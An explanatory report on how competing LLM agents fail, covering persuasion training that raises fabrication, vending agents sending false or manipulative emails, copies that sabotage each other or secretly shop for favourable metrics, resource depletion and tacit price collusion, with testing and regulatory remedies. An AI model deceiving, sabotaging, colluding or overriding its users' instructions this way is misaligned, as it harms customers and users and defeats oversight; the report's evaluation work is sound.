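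The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share for Llama with a 22.3% rise in disinformation for a different model, Qwen. Qwen's own gain in vote share in that case was 2.4%.

Harm sometimes fell after training. Llama's social media posts, for example, became more popular with the simulated audience while containing less disinformation. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city. The trained models again won more often, but harm fell in 7 of the 20 comparisons, compared with 2 of 20 for the original audience. The evidence is most consistent for misrepresentation and populism, which rose in every comparison with both audiences, although the rises in misrepresentation were small in absolute terms.

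### Whether the result generalises

To check the simulated customers against real people, El and Zou asked 38 participants to compare sales pitches that Llama had written before and after text-feedback training. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), which matches the simulation. But they judged only which pitch made them more likely to buy, and El and Zou did not run this check for Qwen or for the other markets.

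The simulated audience is a less convincing guide to how much harm would occur. It judged only the messages, so it had little chance to penalise invented details. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and may punish fabrication. In addition, some of the simulated people were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of competition either. Both versions in each training comparison came from the same model, so the model learned to please an audience without having to respond to a rival's moves.

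The closest thing to an independent replication of El and Zou's work did not include a competitor. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and rewarded them for making a simulated juror more confident of guilt. With a sceptical juror, the number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. This supports El and Zou's warning about training models to win people over, but suggests that the reward for persuasion is enough to cause the harm without a competitor.

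Wei and colleagues also compared remedies. Explaining which tactics were unacceptable helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Training the model to recognise fabrications made it much better at spotting them, but it kept using unacceptable tactics about as often. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unacceptable tactic cut their number by more than half, but the model's persuasiveness improved less. Combining the penalty with clear instructions and examples of honest persuasion by a stronger model gave the best balance.

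Agents in a market can become less accurate even if nobody trains them to win. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents paid for the text they generated, and those with lower operating costs spread through the population. No agent knew how the market rewarded it, but accuracy still collapsed because short, useless answers cost less.

### Stronger models in a competitive market

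El and Zou, and Wei and colleagues, trained only small models. Evidence on stronger models comes mainly from simulations in which they compete without having been trained to do so. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails between agents that each ran a vending-machine business for a simulated year, usually four to a location. Across 20 runs with 13 models, an AI judge classified 12.6% of the emails as containing a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude, and every run included such emails. With AI judges from two other companies, the rates were 11.5% and 10.4%.

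About two thirds of these emails made false factual claims, and many may have been careless rather than deliberate. For example, agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in their bank records. The judge could read a summary of the sender's reasoning for 218 flagged emails and found explicit intent in 33, though such summaries can leave intent out. A careless false claim is as bad for the customer as a deliberate one, but requiring agents to check their records before making a claim could prevent only the careless ones.

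The results also suggest testing agents with misaligned partners and with low stock. Agents that had recently received a misaligned email from a partner had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back, so a test with only well-behaved partners may understate the problem. Low stock raised the odds by a factor of 1.58, although this result was weaker with the other judges. A model's profit when working alone did not predict how often it sent misaligned emails, so an operator can't assume that a more capable model will be more honest.

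Li and colleagues found that agents averaged $3,076 in profit alone and $1,447 in competition. They did not compare misconduct between the two settings, so competition may not have caused it. Profit is also a poor guide to conduct. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a vending simulation in which Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids.

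### Conflicting instructions

Agents can also conflict when their users unknowingly ask for incompatible things. Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model it tested.

With every model, the agents quickly took each other's changes for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other. Some episodes ended when one agent shut the others out by force, others when all but one gave up or all three accepted a truce. The rest were never resolved. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

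These truces count against the strongest version of Anthropic's view that greater intelligence does not naturally lead to coordination, since one of the most capable models tested almost always made peace. But Mythos-class models often shut the other agents out first and reversed this later, and a more capable agent can do such damage faster. The models also differ in how Anthropic trained them, so the experiment cannot show whether greater ability produced the truces. Developers therefore have good reason to expect that a model can learn to make peace, but they can't assume that their next model will.

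All three agents in each episode were copies of one model, which may have made agreement easier. An operator should also test its agent alongside one that refuses every truce. For a baseline, the operator could replace the other agents with a faulty program that keeps undoing its agent's work. If the agent sabotages the program too, the problem is how it handles obstacles in general.

Agents that reach a truce can still fail the users who instructed them. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a tournament to find out which programming language performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. Its reasoning included a warning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions.

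The tournament stopped the fighting, but none of the users had agreed to it, and two of them lost. In other episodes, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. That is usually the better outcome, so a test should count conflicts that agents refer to a person separately from those they settle themselves.

### Identical agents and crowded queues

Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Similar agents can also settle on cooperation, and the copies of DUOS described earlier cooperated almost perfectly.

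Suppose 30 agents use a service that fails if ten or more of them call it in the same minute, and each calls it in 10% of minutes. If they act independently, the service fails in about one minute out of 2,200. If they all call in the same minutes, it fails in one minute out of ten. Both cases average three calls a minute, so a test that measured only average demand would find no difference.

Limited capacity can also give each agent a reason to send too many requests. If four agents each send one request a second and a queue picks among the requests at random, each agent gets a quarter of the capacity. An agent that sends two while the others still send one gets two fifths. If all four send two, each gets a quarter again, but the queue has twice as many requests to handle.

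In an Anthropic experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. The acceptance rate is weak evidence of how many jobs were lost, because the run was extreme and it is unclear how many jobs the system could have accepted. The volume of requests is still worrying, because it could disrupt everyone else who uses the system. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but expects the forum's success to depend on the model and its instructions.

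### A shared energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) is the best-controlled test of scarcity. Four copies of one model each managed a household's electricity for 24 rounds, and each was told to keep its own supply running. Each household could store energy in a battery, cut its use, and add to or draw from a shared reserve. The agents could not communicate, but their prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity.

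The reserve refilled in each round by

r × S × (1 − S/K),

where S is the energy in it, K is its capacity and r is the refill rate. It refills fastest when half full. The four households together needed 11 kWh a round from the reserve, and the researchers changed only r, so that this need was 80%, 100%, 110% or 120% of the fastest possible refill. The 80% condition serves as the baseline, because everyone can then take what they need without draining the reserve.

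The table shows how far the reserve was below half full, on average, across ten runs in each condition.

| Model | 80% | 100% | 110% | 120% | 120%, with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 13% | 39% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24% | 46% | 10% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 58% | 58% |

At 120%, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs with ordinary reasoning. At least 93% of the resulting supply shortfall came in the second half of the runs, so the agents' early choices hurt the same households later. Only Gemini clearly benefited from more time to reason.

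Small savings at the start could have prevented this. The reserve began half full, at 30 kWh, and at that level it gained 9.17 kWh a round. Ignoring wear on the reserve, each household needed to save only about 0.46 kWh a round, out of 10 kWh of night-time demand, to keep the reserve steady. The longer households waited, the more they had to save, because an emptier reserve refills more slowly.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the depletion a system-level failure, but their calculation suggests that self-interested agents could have avoided it under the same rules if they had been more far-sighted. In the calculation, households kept the reserve at or above half full when each valued supply in the next round at 95% of supply now. At 90%, they drained it much as the models did. The calculation considers only simple strategies in which each household always contributes, saves and requests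 the same fractions, and the experiment did not mix different models or include communication.

### When to hold back deployment

An operator should decide before testing how much harm it will accept, since good sales figures can make almost any rate seem tolerable afterwards.

| Test result | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| An agent sabotages another user's work, even if a truce follows | Hold back until the agent cannot do this without a person's approval |
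| Training raises sales and also raises false claims above the agreed limit | Hold back the trained version |
| Agents drain a shared resource that they could have sustained | Hold back the group, and retest with limits on use or better agents |
| Requests grow much faster than the number of agents | Hold back the group until each agent has a fixed limit |
| Harm appears only in some languages or mixes of agents | Deploy only where the agents passed, if the operator can control this |
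| A large percentage rise rests on a handful of cases | Run more tests before deciding |

The share of conflicts that end peacefully is not enough to assess sabotage. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 sessions a month, and one in 1,000 leads to a conflict between agents with conflicting instructions. If 98% of these ten conflicts end in a truce, about one every five months will not. But if the agents damage each other's work before making peace, as many as ten conflicts a month could still harm users.

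## Testing for collusion

The agents in the last set of tests damaged each other's work or failed their own users. Colluding agents can serve all their principals well while harming people outside the group, as petrol stations harm drivers by keeping prices high. Making the agents more faithful to their principals won't reduce this harm. The control and cooperation scores described earlier use only the principals' payoffs, so such collusion would count as a success. An assessor therefore has to measure the harm to outsiders.

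Researchers disagree about what counts as collusion between sellers. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), some use the word for any price above the competitive level, because the higher price is what harms buyers. Others use it only when sellers keep prices high by rewarding each other for doing so and punishing anyone who undercuts. Liability under competition law depends mostly on whether the sellers agreed.

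### When a high price can last

Suppose n sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and buyers choose the cheapest. If the sellers compete only once, the price falls to cost, because a seller could slightly undercut any higher price and take the whole market. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives the conditions under which repeated competition can keep the price above cost.

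Let π be the sellers' total profit per round at the high price, so each gets π/n. With a discount factor of γ, keeping the price high forever is worth

π/n × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = π/(n(1 − γ))

to each seller. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes all of π once. The others then drop their price to cost for good, and nobody earns anything more. Keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting if π/(n(1 − γ)) ≥ π, or

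γ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

For sellers to keep the price high, the discount factor γ must be at least 0.5 with two sellers, 0.67 with three and 0.875 with eight. If three coffee shops share $120 a week equally, each gets $40. At γ = 0.6, keeping the price high is worth 40/0.4 = $100 to each shop, so a shop does better to undercut the others and take that week's $120. At γ = 0.7, keeping the price high is worth $133, which is more than a shop would get by undercutting. When shares are unequal, the smallest seller has the most to gain by undercutting, and a seller with a share s of the market will keep the price high only if γ ≥ 1 − s.

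For software that changes prices every day, this condition rules out very little. If sellers discount the future only at an interest rate of 10% a year, γ is about 0.9997 per day, which is high enough to meet the condition even with thousands of sellers. But charging cost in every round is also an equilibrium, like the uncooperative outcome in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Researchers have therefore run experiments to find out which equilibrium sellers reach.

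### Threats or incomplete learning

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each seller keeps a table Q(s, a) of the long-run profit it expects from charging price a in situation s. After each round it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[profit + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

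where α is the learning rate, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the prices a′ that the seller could charge there. In the main version, a situation is the pair of prices from the last round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations, so the table has 3,375 entries. The sellers try many random prices at first and almost none by the end.

Without communicating, the sellers learned to charge somewhat less than a monopolist would but much more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one seller to undercut, its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues interpreted the rival's response as punishment. Prices were lower with more sellers but still high with three or four. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, so it was unclear whether real firms would use such programs.

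Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and then examined the sellers' policies with learning switched off. Their *collusion index* is 0 at the competitive price (1.473 in this market, where cost is 1) and 1 at the monopoly price (1.925). The index averaged 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78.

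They found the same price cuts and recoveries, but in 960 pairs the rival also cut its price after a forced price rise. In 914 pairs, play returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible situation, so the recovery would have followed any disturbance. A one-round undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, which is consistent with the punishment account. However, the best plan against the rival's fixed policy earned 17.5% more on average than keeping to the high price.

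An example shows how both can be true. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a day when both prices are high and 6 when both are low. If only one seller's price is low, that seller earns 15 and the other earns 4. After being undercut, the rival cuts its price for one day and then always raises it again. A seller that undercuts for one day and then returns to the high price earns 15 + 4 = 19 over two days, less than the 20 it would have earned by keeping its price high. But if it keeps its price low for good, it earns 15 and 6 on alternate days, or 21 every two days.

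*Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes *genuine* collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain high prices, from *spurious* collusion, in which high prices last because the sellers have failed to find a profitable undercut. The sellers in this experiment show some of each. Retaliation makes the simplest undercut unprofitable, but the sellers stopped experimenting before they found better ones. In five pairs that trained until their policies were stable, the best plan still gained 10.4%. These results come from one simple algorithm and may not hold for other learners.

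Buyers pay about a fifth more than the competitive price in either case, but the remedy depends on the explanation. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from separate runs, the index fell to 0.13. Replacing one firm's software could therefore break up this kind of collusion, at least until the new pair learned to raise prices again.

### Sellers that run on language models

Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but didn't say how, or that its competitor was a program. The agents could see each other's prices but couldn't exchange messages.

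Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts, and were higher when the prompt repeated the importance of profit than when it mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. When Fish and colleagues repeated the test using the first prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, which corresponds to a collusion index of about 0.70.

To find out why, the researchers returned to earlier points in the GPT-4 runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised its next price by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Fear of a price war is therefore part of the explanation, but probably a small part. The agents also retaliated only mildly. Under the prompt that led to higher prices, they followed a rival's 10-cent cut with a cut of about 1 cent in the next round.

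*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how differences between sellers affect prices, mostly using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents were told to value future profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
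| One patient agent and one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Three sellers took longer than two but raised prices more, so adding sellers did not steadily reduce collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that mixing DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT models in the same market did not by itself reduce collusion either, and that a single participant could determine how high prices went.

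How a firm sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical products, a market in which most standard learning algorithms end up pricing near cost. Language-model agents that saw the full price history and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries, and assigned probabilities to a range of prices for the next 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. An audit of only the model and its prompt could miss this difference.

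### When agents can talk

In August 2026, Anthropic described a pricing game with three to eight agents, each with a wholesale cost of 10 and told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". These agreements are clear evidence of collusion, though nobody had told the agents to cooperate.

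Without the channel, the agents used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because sellers with the same cost and product would also match prices if they competed hard. If all eight charged 10.01, buyers would get an excellent deal, while a shared price of 18 would be concerning. Anthropic does not report the prices, the number of runs, or what happened when an agent undercut the others.

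### Whether collusion outlasts its cause

An operator that discovers collusion might remove the reward for it or replace one of the agents. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested both remedies in a setting without prices. Two agents checked each other's code, and a rule allowed them to accept it only after reading the complete record of the other's tests. Messages were too short to carry that record, so the rule required the agents to reject everything, but the reward usually favoured accepting. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted.

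He saved 15 histories per model once collusion had formed, then continued each one under different conditions. "Replacing" an agent meant wiping its memory. The table shows the percentage of later episodes that were collusive.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, and the agents know | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Penalty for each violation, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
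| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Past messages deleted, reward stops | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for replacing one agent are misleading because only the new agent followed the rule. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its decisions, depending on the model. Unlike the Q-learning sellers, it kept its habit with a new partner. Wiping both memories removed the habit, but deleting only part of the memory often did not.

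The most useful remedy was to remove the cause, a limit on message length that had made the original rule impossible to satisfy. When Cahyono lifted the limit, the agents read the full records and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. He regards the first violations as a reasonable adaptation and is more concerned that they continued after the reward had stopped. He selected pairs that had started colluding fairly quickly, which may exaggerate how persistent collusion is. His attempts to repeat the test with prices failed because even new agents did not price competitively, so it is still unknown whether price collusion lasts in the same way.

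### A test procedure

These experiments suggest four tests for a pricing agent, run in a simulated market where the assessor knows demand and costs.

1. **Set the benchmarks.** Calculate the competitive and monopoly prices. Then check that an agent selling alone finds the monopoly price, and that agents told to care only about the current round find the competitive one. Those of Keppo and colleagues came within 5% of both. If the agents fail this check, a high price may just mean that they are bad at pricing.
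2. **Force deviations.** Make one agent undercut for one round, for several rounds and for the rest of the run, and compare its profit each time with what it would have earned at the high price. Also force a price rise. If all the undercuts lose money because rivals retaliate, threats probably sustain the price. If a longer undercut pays, the agents have missed an opportunity. A rival that reacts to a rise as it does to a cut may simply be returning to its usual price.
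3. **Swap partners.** Save a run once prices are high, and continue it from the same point with a new partner. Try a fresh copy, an agent from another run and another company's model, with the remaining agent's memory kept and then wiped.
4. **Turn communication on and off.** Compare a private channel, public prices only, and rivals' prices hidden or delayed.

Tests for collusion should give the agents the same prompts, data and memory as in real use. Asking a model about its intentions is no substitute for testing it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not.

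A regulator may have access to only one firm's software, but *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) considers a regulator that can query several firms' fixed policies and map how each combination of prices leads to the next. Some features of these maps, such as how many combinations lead directly to the final prices, were strongly correlated with the collusion index. A regulator can use such a feature to flag a suspicious market but not to prove that threats sustain the prices, because the Q-learning sellers returned to the same prices after almost any disturbance.

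*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a test for a single seller that estimates its *swap regret*, the extra profit it could have made by replacing each price it used with a better one, given what its rivals charged. With high probability, a seller passes if its regret is below a chosen limit and fails if its regret is more than twice that limit. Halving the limit requires about four times as many rounds. Sellers fail whether they keep prices high for fear of retaliation or because they never discovered undercutting, so the test can catch harmful pricing without settling the dispute about its cause.

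### Innocent explanations

Prices can be well above cost without collusion. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, products differ slightly, so some customers stay with a seller that charges more, and even the competitive price is 47% above cost. An assessor who used cost as the benchmark would find collusion in every run.

Prices that move together are also weak evidence of collusion. If the wholesale price of coffee rises, every shop has a reason to charge more. To separate this from a response to rivals, the assessor can raise only one seller's cost and measure how much the others raise their prices. Competitive sellers also respond to their rivals' prices, so the assessor should compare the result with the response expected under the competitive benchmark.

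Two copies of the same model may also set matching prices because they process the same sales data in the same way, even if neither has any information about the other. The assessor can rerun one agent's decisions with different past prices for its rival. If the agent's price doesn't change, it wasn't responding to the rival. That would rule out retaliation, but buyers would still be worse off if both copies made the same mistake and charged too much.

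Tests can also miss collusion. In Cahyono's experiment, an agent whose memory had been wiped always followed the rule in its first episode, even when collusion soon formed again, so the agent would have passed a one-episode test.

### What competition law prohibits

In the United States, sellers may generally match each other's prices if they have not agreed to do so. *Slaying the Pricing Hydra* (2026) explains that a firm does not violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, by following a competitor's price increase without a prior agreement. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* reports that in *Cendyn v. Gibson*, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that Las Vegas hotels' independent decisions to use one company's pricing program were not enough to show an agreement.

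But firms can break the law without contacting each other directly. In a *hub-and-spoke* arrangement, competitors coordinate through a common supplier, such as a company that collects their private data and recommends prices to all of them. Linklaters' *Pricing tools in the crosshairs* cites the Eturas case in the European Union and the action against RealPage in the United States as examples. California has gone further than other states, according to Cooley's *Navigating Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Software* (2026). Since January 1, 2026, its law has expressly prohibited using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to fix prices or restrain trade.

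It is less clear how the law applies to agents that learn by themselves to keep prices high. Goodwin's *Algorithmic Pricing and AI-Powered Evidence* (2026) calls this a fundamental challenge, because competition law has historically required an agreement or a concerted practice. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) argues that courts should treat such pricing as a tacit agreement and could order firms to avoid these algorithms without controlling prices. Courts have not adopted this proposal as a general rule.

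By these standards, the agents in Anthropic's game that matched public prices probably wouldn't have broken US law if they had been real sellers. The agents that agreed on minimum prices are a harder case, because their principals may not have known about the agreement. Hovenkamp, in *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, points out that the Sherman Act requires an agreement but doesn't specify who must make it.

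Firms should not count on ignorance as a defence. In a speech in May 2026, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." According to Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code*, he also said that software makes collusion easier to detect because it leaves logs, queries and timestamps. If a firm's agents negotiate a minimum price in a private channel, investigators may be able to read the whole conversation, even if nobody at the firm has read it.

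## Changing the rules that agents work under

Making pricing agents more faithful to their owners does not lower prices, and two faithful agents still defect in a prisoner's dilemma played once. When each agent already does what its principal asked, the remaining option is to change the rules of the game. *Mechanism design* means choosing those rules so that self-interested play leads to a wanted outcome. Examples include rating schemes that give people no reason to lie and bonuses that lead two groups to learn a skill at the same rate.

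### A mediator for the prisoner's dilemma

A *mediator* is a third party that players can let act for them. Suppose a mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and will defect for a player who delegates alone. Nobody has to delegate, and the payoffs for cooperating and defecting stay the same. The table shows A's payoff first.

| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
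|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | −1, −1 | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |
| **A cooperates** | −3, 0 | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | −2, −2 | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B delegates, A gets −1 by delegating and at best −2 by refusing. B faces the same choice, so both delegate and each gets −1 instead of the −2 they get without a mediator.

A also risks nothing by delegating. If B refuses, the mediator defects for A, as A would have done anyway. Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium, because A gets −2 either way if B is certain to defect. But even a small chance that B will delegate makes delegating better than defecting. This depends on the mediator keeping to its plan. If B expected the mediator to cooperate for A even when B didn't delegate, B would defect and get 0.

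Mediation is harder in larger groups. Suppose three players each have 1 unit to keep or put into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. Everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. If a mediator contributes on behalf of the players who delegate to it whenever at least two do so, the third player gets 2 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), learning agents exploited a simple mediator in this way. A mediator trained under an extra constraint learned to punish free-riding, and all the agents then delegated, in groups of up to 25.

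Punishing someone who refuses to delegate can also hurt those who do, though. If the mediator contributes only when all three delegate, one refusal leaves everyone with a payoff of 1. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) gives the example of a mediator that sends everyone who delegated to the same restaurant as the person who refused, which hurts the refuser but also does serious harm to the others.

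### Whether language models use such rules

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several rule changes in four social dilemmas. They used six model setups, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and told each agent to maximise its own points. When the rule change was a mediator or a contract, each agent proposed a design and the group voted on which to use. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

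| Rule added | Even mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners each round, with a record of past moves | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Same partner each round | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

Selection for self-interest reduced cooperation in the unchanged games and increased it under the new rules. The weaker models, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, often failed to delegate even when delegating was in their interest. The experiment assumed perfect enforcement and simple games with known payoffs, so it shows that capable agents can use good rules, but not that anyone can enforce such rules in a real market.

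### Practical instruments

| Instrument | Failure it addresses | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Prices or quotas | Agents drain or crowd a shared resource | Agents respond to prices, or someone can meter and cap their use |
| Identity and reputation | Agents cheat and move on | Agents can't cheaply get new identities, and others use their records sensibly |
| Enforceable commitments | Agents defect because they can't rely on each other | Others can verify an agent's actions and collect payment |
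| Limits on communication | Agents agree to collude, or pass on malicious instructions | Agents need the channel to do the harm |
| Liability | Agents harm outsiders | Harm can be traced to someone who controls the agent and can pay |
| Referral to a person | Instructions conflict, or an agent exceeds its authority | The agent recognises the problem, and the person has time to judge it |

**Prices and quotas.** In the hardest condition of the energy experiment described earlier, a quota of 2.29 kWh per household per round would have kept the reserve steady, if wear is ignored. A price can limit requests to a crowded queue. In the earlier queue example, sending a second request raised an agent's share of the capacity by 15 percentage points, so a charge per request greater than the value of that extra share would remove the reason to send it. These calculations show what the rules should achieve,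 but the experiments did not test either rule.

**Identity and reputation.** The evidence on reputation is discouraging. Tewolde and colleagues found that agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Giving agents more detail about their partners' past did not help either. Reputations can also be faked if one person runs many agents and has them vouch for each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

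**Enforceable commitments.** Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator then gives −2 instead of 0, and cooperating against a defector gives −1 instead of −3, so cooperating is now the best response to either move. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, prove a general version for Markov games in which the players can observe everything. They show that if the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every equilibrium that relies only on credible threats gives the best total payoff. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues tested, however, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect. Contracts could also help sellers enforce a cartel, so a platform should not enforce every agreement that its agents want.

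**Limits on communication.** Closing a private channel can stop agents from agreeing on minimum prices, but they can still match public prices. Reid and colleagues also warn that training agents to avoid detection by a message monitor may encourage hidden signals. An alternative is to penalise suspicious market outcomes directly.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested rule changes on pairs of agents that chose how much of several products to sell. Agents in such markets can collude by dividing the products between them. One program looked for evidence of this in public market data, and another applied penalties from a published list, without directly changing the agents' decisions. Severe collusion fell from 50% of 90 runs to 5.6%. Telling the agents in their prompt not to collude did not reliably reduce collusion. Both the penalties and the measure of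 collusion relied on market outcomes, so the test might have missed agents that found a different way to collude.

The case for liability rests more on legal and economic reasoning than on experiments with agents. If a firm expects to pay ordinary damages for only one in four of the harms its agents cause, it bears only a quarter of the cost. Harm is also hard to trace when each company keeps its own logs. Reid and colleagues note that some harms result from many reasonable actions, none of them decisive, as when thousands of assistants each hold one spare restaurant table.

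**Referral to a person.** Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Asking a person to confirm the deal before signing would have prevented this. Agents act too fast for people to review every action, so this remedy suits large or irreversible decisions. It also suits conflicts between users. Some of Anthropic's agents settled such conflicts by running a tournament instead of asking a person.

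### Mediating the design of agents

People also compete when they choose the model, prompt and tools of the agent they deploy. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) proposes that mediators intervene at this stage. In one example, two parties use agents to bargain over a contract. Each can choose a strong or a cheap model, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices, which helps it bargain.

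| Choice of agents | First party | Second party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models, with the tool (the only Nash equilibrium) | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Strong models, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, without the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both parties would prefer strong models and no tool to the equilibrium, but neither has a reason to make that change on its own. If a platform bans the tool, they end up in the last of the three rows, which has the highest total.

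A platform can also promise payments. For example, two companies must choose a message format for their agents. If both choose ordinary language, the first company gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose a structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If the formats differ, each gets −2. The platform promises the first company an extra 6 if it chooses ordinary language and the second chooses the structured format. Ordinary language is then the first company's best choice whatever the second does, so the second chooses it too, and the platform never has to pay.

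These methods need a mediator with the power to ban tools or make credible payments. A commercial platform may have that power, but Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that open-source projects often lack it. Their examples also assume that the mediator knows everyone's payoffs.

### Incentives for agents that are still learning

A mediator that doesn't know the agents' payoffs has to learn them while the agents are learning too. Helou proposes a two-phase method for this. Suppose driving at night is worth $5 a week to a customer and costs an insurer $20 a week in expected claims. A weekly discount slightly above $5 for not driving at night would leave both better off, but the insurer doesn't know how much the customer values night driving. In the first phase, the insurer tries different discounts and estimates how large a discount changes the customer's behaviour. In the second, it uses these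 estimates to steer behaviour towards the highest total payoff.

The average loss in total welfare approaches zero over time, under assumptions about how the customer explores and how small its regret is, but the loss may be large in the first phase. Customers may also hold out for larger discounts if they realise that their early choices set later offers. Helou cites separate work on agents that mislead a learning principal in this way.

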